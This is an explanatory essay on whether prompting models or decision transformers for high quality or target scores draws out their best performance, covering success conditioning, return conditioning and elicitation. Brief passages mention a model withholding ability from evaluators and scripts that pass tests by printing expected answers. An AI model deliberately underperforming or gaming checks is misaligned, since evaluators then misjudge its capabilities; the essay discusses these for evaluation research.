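# Does a model told to do its best reach its best?

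## What counts as a model's best, and how can one ask for it?

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and users often ask them for high-quality answers by writing "you are an expert programmer" or moving a setting from medium to maximum. Developers can also label training texts as good or bad and later request the good label, or give the model the score they would like its output to earn.

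Telling a model to do its best might get the most out of it, do nothing, or produce work that only looks better. Experiments have to settle which happens, but they are hard to interpret without some idea of what a request does inside a text predictor, and of what "its best" could mean for a system that answers differently each time.

### How a model continues text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) advises against describing this as predicting the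 "next best word". Developers often limit the draw to the most probable tokens, but nothing in the procedure itself ranks continuations by quality.

The probabilities for the next word depend on all the earlier text that fits in the model's window, so a detail near the beginning can affect words much later. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* gives the example of a scene in a bar. A model that used only the last few words would be without the information that the scene is in a bar, and might continue with a three-course menu. One can describe what a better model does by supposing that each document has a hidden context, which shifts the probabilities of all its words.

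Quality can be part of that hidden context. Collections of code contain careful scripts and broken ones, and a model that continued every broken script with flawless code would be a poor predictor. Training therefore pushes it to estimate which kind of author it has in front of it. If q stands for the kind of author, the prediction is a weighted average:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(q | text) × P(next token | text, q), summed over all q

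Suppose careful authors wrote 20 percent of the scripts in the training data and sloppy authors wrote the rest. Suppose also that 60 percent of the careful authors' scripts open with a comment explaining how to use them, compared with 10 percent of the sloppy authors' scripts. If a script opens with such a comment, the probability that a careful author wrote it rises from 20 percent to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60 percent. The comment doesn't affect whether the program runs, but the rest of the script will probably be better because the comment is evidence of a careful author. A request for quality can likewise help or backfire by serving as evidence about the author.

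In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a toy case to test whether models make such inferences. He generated 10,000 documents of an imaginary encyclopedia, each a list of ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Without instructions, a small network trained on these texts produced the three kinds of document in nearly equal shares, as in the data. Partway through a document, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author 98 percent of the time. Andreas could also make the network imitate one kind of author. When he set its starting state to the average for that kind, it wrote that author's propositions 89 percent of the time.

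Those authors differed in belief, though, not in skill. Andreas also describes an example with real text, from earlier work by Radford and colleagues, that has a similar limit. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single unit that predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92 percent accuracy. Forcing that unit high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. The unit tracked what reviewers thought of the product, so the result doesn't show whether a model keeps a similar estimate of how well a text is written.

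Chat assistants also go through post-training, in which developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this mostly refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model still predicts. If they are right, the picture of a hidden author still applies to the assistants people use. But Anthropic's summary of the work, *persona selection model*, raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training may make assistants less like simulated characters, and notes that the scale of post-training already grew substantially during 2025. The older experiments are therefore a weaker guide to current systems than to plain text predictors.

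### Four ways of asking

Conditioning a model on a fact means having it produce output as it would be distributed given that fact. A request for quality is an attempt to supply such a fact, for example that the author is careful or that the script earned full marks. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives the example of writing a bash script that reads a matrix such as [1,2],[3,4],[5,6] and prints its transpose, here [1,3,5],[2,4,6]. A request for quality can be added to this task in four forms.

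| Way of asking | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Quality tag | The task, under a label that developers attached to the best scripts during training, such as a line reading "quality: high" |
| Numerical target | The task, under the score the script should earn, such as "tests passed: 20 of 20" |
| Plain instruction | The task, after a sentence such as "You are an expert shell programmer; write the best script you can" |
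| Effort setting | The task with its wording unchanged, and a separate control set to "max" |

A quality tag stands for whatever developers used it to mark in training, such as scripts that passed a test suite or scripts from popular projects. If the tag did not appear in training, the model can rely only on the ordinary meaning of the tag's words. Andreas cites earlier language models trained with the identity of a text's author as an input, and takes their improved controllability as some evidence that explicit labels help.

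When the labels are numerical scores, one can ask for a score higher than any in the training data. Researchers have tested this mainly with the decision transformer, a model that chooses actions in games or robot simulations after receiving a target return, the total reward it is to achieve in one episode.

Plain instructions work without special training labels because words like "expert" appear in millions of the ordinary documents a model is trained on, and post-training teaches it to follow requests. A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a model who it is. An early example comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans chose so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas recounts that a model answered about 38 percent of them truthfully after a neutral prompt, 58 percent after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor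 Smith", and less than 20 percent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. These differences are large, given that the prompts contained no facts about the questions. But the Professor Smith prompt also included truthful sample answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the persona. The score also doesn't show whether the model got the other 42 percent wrong because it didn't know the answers or despite knowing them.

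An effort setting is a different sort of request because it changes how much work the model does. Current assistants can write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and the setting guides how much of it they write. OpenAI offers values from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes low, medium and high effort as modes that models learn, so the setting resembles the trained tag. Anthropic's developer guide, *Effort*, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", meaning that a model on low effort still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at a higher level. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic adds that effort barely changes the length of the reply, and tells developers to set length and tone in the prompt. At least for that model, reasoning and presentation have separate controls,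 whereas the words "be thorough" may change both.

### Ability, performance and budget

Performance is what a model does on a given occasion, while ability is what it can do, which one has to infer. A text predictor can easily perform below its ability. Marks and colleagues observe that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes an understanding of long multiplication. A model with that understanding might still write down a wrong product if the preceding text looks like the homework of a pupil who gets most sums wrong, because a wrong answer would then be a good prediction.

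A model's failure at a task does not prove that it lacks the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal state can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only by training. Asking a model to do its best may bring out a latent capability, but it cannot teach the model a programming language it never learned.

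A single success also does not prove that a model has an ability. A program that picked tokens at random would eventually produce a correct transpose script, but nobody would say that it can program. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a problem as within a model's ability only if the model can solve it reliably within a finite amount of computation, and treats success as practically absent when the chance per attempt is below about 2.3 percent. At 2.3 percent, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 128 attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. The best that such a model can deliver therefore depends on whether the user asks once or asks many times, checks each script automatically and keeps one that works.

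*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) handles the problem by reporting a floor, roughly the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt, and a ceiling, roughly the share it solves on at least one. In its worked example, a model with four attempts at each of ten tasks solves nine every time and the tenth never, so floor and ceiling are both 90 percent. If it later solves only six of them, again every time, both fall to 60 percent and the model has lost capability. If it still solves nine on some attempts but none on all four, the ceiling stays at 90 percent, the floor drops to zero, and the model has lost reliability. A request for quality could raise the floor without changing the ceiling by making a model do consistently what it already did occasionally, and most users would find that well worth having.

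Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean any method of getting a model to show an ability, including prompts, tools, repeated sampling and further training. A model's best is the highest average score that any permitted method achieves within a given budget. Permitting more methods or increasing the budget can raise this score but never lower it, and the score is undefined until the permitted methods and the budget are specified. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

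A low token cap can cut a model off before it answers. OpenAI shows the matrix task again with a cap of 300 tokens on reasoning and reply together, and includes code to handle a model that reaches the cap before writing any visible answer. It recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens in first experiments. A developer who asked for maximum effort under the 300-token cap might get an empty reply and would learn very little about the model's skill at bash.

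In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give Google DeepMind's answer to how much enhancement to allow when testing a model for dangerous abilities. They define capability elicitation as finding the score that represents the full capabilities likely to be accessible with a certain amount of enhancement after training, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), prompting techniques or more computation at the time of use. The amount is whatever would be "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". A model's best therefore depends on that actor's resources, and it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or teaches it, since an attacker benefits either way. The difference does matter for what *asking* achieves, because a user who types a request changes nothing in the model's weights. Shah and colleagues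 concede that there will always be another way to improve the score, and that "there is no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done".

In practice, evaluators estimate a model's ceiling on a task as the best performance anyone has obtained from it. The elicitation gap is the difference between this ceiling estimate and the model's performance when someone simply asks. Evaluators have sometimes found this gap to be larger than the difference between successive models.

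### What can happen when one asks

In the matrix script example, with invented numbers, 60 of the 100 scripts a model writes when given the bare task pass a set of hidden tests. The ceiling estimate, from the best known prompts and tools, is 90. Someone then adds a request for quality.

| Outcome | Scripts that pass | Outward signs of quality |
|---|---|---|
| The best is reached | About 90 | Any level |
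| Nothing changes | About 60 | About as before |
| Caricature | Perhaps 63 | Much stronger: more comments, longer explanations, claims of robustness |
| Performance falls | 45 | Any level |

A result of 75 would fit none of these rows. It would be a real but partial gain, which may well be common. Outcomes can also overlap. For example, a script may gain neater comments but stop working.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that asking a model for more than it can produce "will often work to elicit whatever those maximum capabilities are". It objects to doing so on safety grounds, because a sufficiently superhuman request leads the model to predict the work of an AI rather than of a person, which adds risk without adding capability. This is a theoretical argument about how predictors should behave, and an exaggerated request could equally lead a model to write text that is boastful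 but no better.

Telling the outcomes apart requires an independent check of correctness, such as tests the model has not seen, because the model's own assessment of its script is not enough. Style has to be measured separately, for example by counting comments or by having people rate how professional the script looks without running it. A grader who combines correctness and style into one score can easily mistake a caricature for a success. Essays and advice have no test suite, so the two are much harder to separate there.

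The comparison also has to hold the amount of reasoning fixed, or at least report it. If a request for excellence doubles the reasoning, the gain may come from the extra computation, and the wording may have helped only by prompting it. Sample size also matters. With 100 scripts in each condition, chance alone typically moves a pass rate of 60 percent by about five points, so the 63 percent in the table could reflect no real change.

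The ceiling estimate is the weakest of these instruments because it is only a lower bound. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes elicitation as enlarging the observed part of what a model can do, with the true boundary somewhere further out. A request may draw out performance that matches today's estimate but falls short of next month's. If a model withholds an ability under every method evaluators try, whether deliberately or because of its training, the estimate will be too low and evaluators will mistake a mediocre result for the model's best.

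## What does conditioning on a high score compute?

If a model answered a request for quality by conditioning exactly on a high score, the result would not necessarily be the best it can do. In some small worked examples, exact conditioning achieves almost nothing, and in others it does harm. For text with a reliable checker, it would succeed every time. These results follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given evidence, and the differences between them depend mostly on how much luck went into the score.

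### Reweighting what the model already does

The theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act. At each step the system is in some state s and takes an action a. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the behaviour policy, β, gives those probabilities for the mix of actions that produced the training data. For simplicity, every episode here ends in either success or failure. V(s) is the probability that β succeeds from state s. Q(s, a) is the probability of success from s if the first action is a and later actions follow β.

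To condition on success is to take each action as often as it occurs, in that state, among the episodes that succeeded. Bayes' rule gives this frequency:

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

In the shorter notation, with π₊ for the success-conditioned policy:

π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Conditioning on a high score multiplies each action's old probability by the ratio of its success rate to the average one. An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. If the behaviour policy never takes an action, its probability stays at zero, however good it would have been.

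Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows how little this can achieve with a two-armed bandit, which is a single choice between two slot machines. Arm 1 pays off 49.5 percent of the time and arm 2 pays off 50.5 percent of the time. The behaviour policy pulls each equally often, so its success rate is 0.5. In 2,000 pulls one would expect 495 successes from arm 1 and 505 from arm 2. Someone who imitates those 1,000 successful pulls will choose arm 1 with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505, and will succeed at a rate of

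0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1 percent of the gap. Enough data would show which arm is better, but the formula doesn't put all the probability on that arm. "Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" (2021), which introduced the model, says that it "simply outputs the optimal actions", a line Russo quotes. The two slot machines show that this isn't true in general.

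If the arms instead succeeded at rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the same calculation would raise the success rate from 0.5 to 0.82, which is 80 percent of the way to the optimum.

### How much exact conditioning can gain

Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, and that its gain equals a quantity he calls action-influence:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / average of Q(s, a))²

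The standard deviation and the average are over actions drawn from the behaviour policy. Action-influence is large when success depends heavily on which action the policy draws. It is zero when all actions succeed equally often or when the policy always takes the same action.

For a single choice the proof is short. The new success rate is the sum of π₊ × Q over all actions, which comes to the average of Q² divided by the average of Q. The relative gain is therefore

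new rate / old rate − 1 = (average of Q² − (average of Q)²) / (average of Q)²

The numerator of this fraction is the variance of Q, so the whole expression is the action-influence. A variance can't be negative, so conditioning can't do harm here. For the two nearly equal arms, the influence is (0.005 / 0.5)², or 0.0001, and 0.5 × 1.0001 gives the 0.50005 found above. For the arms at 0.1 and 0.9, the influence is 0.64, and 0.5 × 1.64 gives 0.82.

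When an episode has many steps, I(s) is the relative gain from changing only the next action. The change doesn't hurt in any state, so the full relative gain from state s, with later actions changed too, is at least I(s).

The success-conditioned policy also turns out to solve an optimisation problem that nobody set out to solve. Many reinforcement learning methods look for the largest improvement within a "trust region", a limited distance from the current policy, because estimates from old data become unreliable further out. Russo shows that success conditioning is the exact solution to

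maximise L(π), subject to: average of χ²(π, β) ≤ average of I(s)

Here L(π) is the gain one would predict for a new policy π by judging its actions at the states the old policy visits. The averages weight each state by how often successful episodes pass through it. The distance χ² (chi-squared) is

χ²(π, β) = Σ (π(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s), summed over all a

Dividing by β means that making a rare action more likely adds a lot to the distance. If the limit on the distance were 1, an action that the behaviour policy takes once in 10,000 times could rise to about 1 percent at most. In other trust-region methods the developer chooses the limit, but here the data determine it, and it is large when success rates vary widely between actions.

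At the solution, the distance, the influence and the predicted relative gain are all equal. A developer can therefore estimate the improvement by measuring how far the policy has moved, without running and grading new episodes. The equality also means that when exact success conditioning fails, it does so by leaving behaviour almost unchanged. If asking a model for quality changes nothing, one innocent explanation would be that the choices the model ordinarily makes had little effect on the score.

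Success conditioning can be repeated, with each round conditioning on the successes of the previous round's policy. Brun and Sun prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) that the success rate then approaches that of the best policy restricted to actions the original policy took. By their formula for single choices, it takes about 230 rounds for the better of Russo's two slot machines to get 99 percent of the pulls. Russo also shows that REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, amounts to success conditioning in small steps, with fresh data after each one. Training can therefore provide hundreds of rounds, while asking a model for a high score provides at most one.

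### When a high score was luck

The guarantee that conditioning does no harm holds only if the condition is the thing one wants. Most scores come in degrees, and people usually want a high average but ask for a high number. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, study this case. With g for the return of an episode, the rule for conditioning on a target return is the same as before:

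π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Their simplest damaging example has a safe arm that always pays 1 − ε and a gamble that pays 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy picks each half the time. With ε = 0.1, the safe arm pays 0.9 and the gamble averages 0.1, so the behaviour policy averages 0.5. The safe arm never pays exactly 1, so conditioning on a return of 1 changes its probability from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0. The conditioned policy therefore always gambles and averages 0.1.

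This is consistent with Russo, because conditioning did improve what it was conditioned on. The chance of a return of exactly 1 doubled, from 5 to 10 percent. But the pulls that paid 1 were all lucky, and a policy that imitates them, in Russo's phrase, "cannot re-create the luck". Asking for 0.9 instead would select the safe arm every time and return nine times as much on average.

Choosing a better target doesn't always help. In another of their examples, a good arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad arm pays 1 with probability 0.1, but the behaviour policy picks the good arm only a tenth of the time. Good-arm pulls that pay 1 and bad-arm pulls that pay 1 each make up 9 percent of the data. Conditioning on a return of 1 therefore picks each arm half the time, for an average return of 0.5. That is a large improvement on the behaviour policy's 0.18, as Russo's theorem would predict, but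 well below the good arm's 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and conditioning on that would do worse.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a gambling environment in which the losses are heavier. The behaviour policy picks each of three actions a third of the time. One of them always pays 1, and the other two are gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A model that conditions on a return of 1 copies those proportions and averages

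2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

although it could have had 1 every time. More data only makes the estimate of these proportions more precise.

The same thing happened in real games. Paster and colleagues trained a decision transformer on Connect Four against an opponent that played perfectly, except that a fifth of the time it failed to place a needed piece in the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a player who stacked pieces in that column, hoping for that mistake. This strategy was reckless, but the games it won appeared to be examples of how to win. On a scale where 1 is a certain win, the decision transformer's best average was 0.80. In a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it won 57 percent of the time, and training on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5 percent of them didn't improve that rate.

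Paster and colleagues addressed this by replacing each episode's return with an average. A second network grouped episodes by what the player did, ignoring how the environment happened to respond, and labelled each episode with its group's average return. A model conditioned on these averages scored 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in 2048, and in the gambling environment it took the safe action every time. They also prove that a policy with unlimited data can reliably reach a goal if and only if learning that an episode reached the goal gives no further information about how the environment responded to the actions. A win that depends on luck does not meet this condition, because knowing that the player won is evidence that the opponent made a mistake.

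### Three conditions for getting what one asks for

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which a model that conditions exactly will come close to the return it is asked for.

- Coverage: at least a share α of the episodes in the data, from every starting state, achieved the target return.
- Near-determinism: at each step, the environment departs from its usual response to an action with probability at most ε.
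- Consistency: the target falls by the reward already received, so that a model asked for 10 that has earned 3 now aims for 7.

If all three hold over episodes of H steps, then

target return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

The consistency condition is easy to meet, since a developer can subtract each reward from the target as it comes in. The other two conditions interact. In the safe-arm example, ε is 0.1, H is 1, and one pull in 20 pays 1, so α is 0.05. The bound is then 0.1 × 22, or 2.2, which is uninformative when returns lie between 0 and 1. The actual shortfall was 0.9. If surprises came once in 1,000 steps instead, the bound would shrink to 0.022. But it would rise to about 10 if only one episode in 10,000 had reached the target, because most of those few successes might be flukes. Lengthening episodes from one step to ten would multiply the bound by 100.

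With no randomness, ε is zero and so is the right-hand side. The model then achieves exactly the return it is asked for, provided that the data contain episodes with that return, so asking for the best attainable return produces the best policy. This result is the strongest theoretical support for telling a model to do its best.

But it assumes unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an environment that responds deterministically, where conditioning favours the right first action only if the target exceeds H/2. An episode that good turns up at most once in 10^(H/2) attempts, or once in ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of individual actions don't need a whole excellent episode in the data, because they can combine good parts of different episodes, which conditioning on returns can't do in general.

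If no episode reached the target, P(g | s) is zero and the formula divides by zero, so probability theory doesn't determine what the model should do. How a network responds to such a target depends on how it generalises, which experiments with target returns can test.

### Setting the bar too high

Asking for "at least" some score is more natural than asking for an exact number. Developers do the same when they train on the top few percent of outputs. Russo analyses this with 100 slot machines that each pay a random amount between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but mostly pay close to 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and rarely pays much more or less than that. The behaviour policy plays every machine equally often, for an average payout of 0.504.

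A cautious method turns each payment into a success or failure at random, with the chance of success equal to the payment. The success rate then equals the average payment, so Russo's guarantee applies in full, but the special arm's share of the pulls rises only from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent. Counting only payments above 0.8 as successes raises its share to about 3 percent instead, because the special arm pays more than 0.8 about 92 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the others. But if the threshold is 0.99, the special arm exceeds it only 1.5 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for a typical volatile arm, so the best arm loses most of its share and the average payment falls below its starting value.

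Russo's formula for this covers any proxy score, meaning a measurable score that stands in for the quality one actually wants:

gain from proxy / gain from true score = √(I of proxy / I of true score) × correlation

The gains are in the true score, from changing a single action. The correlation, which Russo calls alignment, is between how much better than average each action is on the proxy and how much better it is in truth. A demanding proxy helps if it separates actions more sharply and still ranks them correctly. The example of the safe arm and the gamble shows the worst case. Conditioning on the true score would raise the average by 0.32. The proxy "pays exactly 1" has more influence, 1 compared with 0.64, but a correlation of −1. The ratio of the gains is −1.25, so conditioning on the proxy changes the average by −1.25 × 0.32 = −0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1. The extra influence made the drop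 larger because it strengthened a preference for the wrong arm.

### Why text is different

When a language model writes, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The model always gets the token it chooses, whereas a robot can choose the right action and still slip. Suppose also that the checker is fixed, so that the same text always gets the same verdict. Then all the randomness is in the model's choices, so conditioning changes only those choices.

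The consequence is surprisingly strong. Let h(x) be the chance that the model, continuing a partial text x in its ordinary way, ends up with a text that passes. (This is V again, for text.) Conditioning on the checker's approval multiplies the probability of each next token by

h(x with the token added) / h(x)

Over a whole text these ratios cancel, because the top of each is the bottom of the next. What remains is

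P(text | approval) = P(text) × h(finished text) / h(empty text)

For a finished text, h is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so conditioning gives every failing text probability zero. Exact conditioning on a fixed checker's approval would therefore succeed every time. The model in the earlier example, which wrote 60 passing scripts out of 100, would write 100, more than the ceiling estimate of 90. Russo's formula gives the same result. If the whole script is treated as a single action, the action-influence is 0.4 / 0.6, and 0.6 × (1 + 0.4 / 0.6) = 1.

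Exact conditioning would make even a program that picked tokens at random write perfect scripts, as long as its ordinary pass rate was above zero. This suggests a problem with the idea of asking for a model's best. Nearly all the skill would be in h, since someone who knew at every token how likely the rest was to work out would hardly need a model. Sampling until a text passes gives the same result without knowing h, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. That takes fewer than two attempts on average for the script writer, but for the random program it would take longer than anyone could wait.

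So if a real model fails when asked for a passing script, the reason is that it either hasn't learned the right conditional distribution or can't compute it, not that it had bad luck in the environment.

### What a model has learned and what it can compute

Small learning errors can add up over a long text. Russo proves that a model's success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's extra prediction error, measured in natural-log units and summed over the whole text. An average excess of 0.001 per token gives Δ = 0.5 over 500 tokens, and the bound allows a success rate as low as 50 percent where exact conditioning would give 100. This is a worst case, and errors at unimportant tokens may not lower the success rate at all. The bound also applies to a model trained on texts that passed this particular checker. A plain instruction comes with no such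 training, so a model told to "write a script that passes all tests" may produce whatever usually followed such sentences in its training data.

Kim and colleagues found that prompting a model for a feature can make it more common without producing the same texts as exact conditioning. They had Gemma-2B, a small language model, write 30-token texts, with the condition that each contain the word "amazing". Without prompting, about one text in 435 did. Prompting the model to use the word made it far more common. But even among the prompted texts that contained it, the word clustered near the beginning, and the texts were more alike than under exact conditioning, with an average similarity of 0.49 compared with 0.37. Further training to match the exact conditional distribution raised the share of texts containing the word to 42 percent and kept the similarity at 0.37. In a second experiment,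 with stories that had to open sadly and end happily, prompted stories turned cheerful too soon. The models were small and the conditions simple, so the distortion may be milder in current assistants.

Computation limits how exactly a model can condition, however much training data it has. The model must choose each token before writing the rest, and exact conditioning requires computing h, a sum over all possible continuations, at every step. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing such sums is in general at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, even when the only condition is that the text end at a given length. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of an efficient model and an efficient checker, no efficient model that writes from left to right can match the exact conditional distribution unless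 P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". It has one correct continuation, which anyone can check by multiplying. Finding it means factoring the number, which is widely believed to be infeasible when the number is the product of two large enough random primes. A program could produce many such sentences by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that receives the product first can't use that shortcut, even if it is told to try its best.

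Pachet and Roy offer the same kind of explanation for poems that miss the requested metre by one syllable or end on a near rhyme. This is plausible, but their theorems concern the worst case, and twelve syllables are not hard to count. A model can avoid the problem by drafting a line in its reasoning, counting the syllables and correcting the line before replying, much as sampling and checking does.

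A more encouraging theorem by Cao and Vempala concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. If such a network is large enough and minimises its next-token error, no small checker that looks at a limited stretch of tokens can reliably distinguish its text from the training data. So if enough training texts carry a "high quality" tag and all of them pass some simple check, nearly all of the model's texts under that tag should pass too. However, the running time in the guarantee can grow exponentially with the length of the stretch. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect a tag to work for qualities that are easy to recognise within a few sentences, but less reason to expect it to work for a proof or a program whose correctness depends on every part.

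### Graders who make mistakes

Luck matters again when the verdict is partly random, as it is when people rate essays. Suppose readers approve of a sound essay 60 percent of the time and of a careless one 40 percent of the time, and a model writes each equally often. Conditioning on approval makes 60 percent of the essays sound, and new readers then approve of 52 percent of them, up from 50, so luck limits the gain as it did with the two-armed bandit. Conditioning on top marks is riskier, because it can favor an essay that a tenth of readers love and the rest dislike over one that everybody thinks is good. Paster and colleagues also count conversation as a task with randomness, since the model doesn't control what the other person says. The guarantee for text therefore applies better to a single reply than to a long exchange.

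A checker can also be consistently wrong, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method would then produce high-scoring texts that nobody wants. Suppose that of 100 ordinary scripts, 60 are correct, another 5 pass only because they print the answers the tests expect, and the rest fail. Exact conditioning removes the failures and keeps the passing scripts in the same proportions, so 5 in 65 of the new scripts, or about 8 percent, would be fakes. The share would be much larger if the checker gave the fakes higher scores than the correct scripts, as can happen with graders that reward style.

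## What happens when a decision transformer is asked for a record score?

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what a model should do when someone asks for a score that no recorded episode reached. Users of decision transformers routinely make such requests. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), they generally set the first target above the theoretical maximum return, hoping to prompt better play. In experiments, the model seldom does much better than the best episodes it learned from. Whether it does much worse depends on the network's design and the data.

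### How the target works

A decision transformer learns entirely from recorded episodes. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built it on the GPT architecture used for language models, with the steps of an episode in place of words. They write each episode as a sequence:

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃, …

Here s is a state, a is an action, and R is the return-to-go, the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode. An episode with rewards of 2, 0 and 5 has returns-to-go of 7, 5 and 5. A program can compute these returns because the episode is already over.

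Training teaches the network to predict each recorded action from the return-to-go and state just before it, and from the earlier steps in its memory, which covered 30 steps for most of the games. When the actions are discrete, such as the buttons on a game controller, the loss is

loss = average of −log P(aₜ | Rₜ, sₜ, earlier steps)

For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the loss is the average squared difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. Neither loss weights steps by score, so a step from an episode with a return of 2 counts as much as a step from one with a return of 200. From the low-scoring step, the network learns how players act when they are about to earn 2.

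At test time, a person sets the first return-to-go to the target return. After each action, the program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, as the consistency condition requires, adds the new state, and has the network choose the next action. If the model earns exactly the target return, the return-to-go is zero at the end of the episode.

An earlier method, upside-down reinforcement learning, works in nearly the same way. In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) gave agents commands that specify an amount of reward and the time in which to earn it. At each step, the pseudocode in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) subtracts the reward just received from the desired reward, and one from the desired time. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (2022) points out that an empty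 command turns the method into behavioural cloning, which is imitation of the data. Imitation is therefore the natural baseline for judging what a target adds.

### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues had their clearest success on Key-to-Door, a small puzzle in which an agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. The agent is rewarded only at the end. They trained models on 10,000 episodes of random moves, which succeed about 3 percent of the time. Plain imitation of these episodes succeeded 1.6 percent of the time, while a decision transformer given a high target succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. But imitating only the successful episodes worked just as well, at 95.1 percent, so the high target seems to have had the same effect as filtering out the failed episodes.

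Chen and colleagues then varied the target over a wide range. Higher targets went with higher returns on every task. Returns matched the targets almost perfectly in the video game Pong and for HalfCheetah and Walker, two simulated robots that have to run or walk. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the model could exceed the best return in the data when given a target above it, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

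The scores in "Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" give some reason to doubt that the target was responsible. The target was about the best recorded return for two of the four Atari games, and about five times that for the other two.

| Game | Target | Target compared with best recorded return | Score with target | Score of plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | About equal | 77 | 41 |
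| Pong | 20 | About equal | 17 | 10 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | About 5 times | 2,216 | 2,464 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | About 5 times | 1,129 | 969 |

The best recorded return in Seaquest would be about 290, yet plain imitation, with no target, scored 969. An imitator would rarely triple the best score it has seen, so the recorded returns and the final scores may not be on the same scale. Either way, the request can't account for most of the excess over 290. The model with the extreme target beat the imitator by 160 points, which is about the size of the variation between training runs, and there were only three runs. In Qbert, that model did slightly worse than the imitator, but the difference was again within the variation between runs.

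The target clearly helped in Breakout, and probably in Pong, where the data contained episodes about as good as the one requested. The recordings for those two games also contain much more expert play, so the comparison isn't clean. For the robots, Chen and colleagues usually set the target at an expert's return, but they found that half that worked better for HalfCheetah because its recordings contained relatively low returns.

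### Targets above the data

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover tested high targets more systematically in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They compared the decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step. Both learned to control simulated robots from three kinds of data. The "medium" data come from a controller about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" data contain all of a learner's episodes up to the point where it reached that level, so most are poor. The "medium-expert" data mix the medium controller's episodes with an expert's.

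With the Walker robot and medium-replay data, RvS's return matched its target up to roughly the best recorded return, then dropped rapidly as the target rose further. RvS showed no such drop on the other two datasets, where good episodes are more common. The decision transformer showed no such drop on any of the three.

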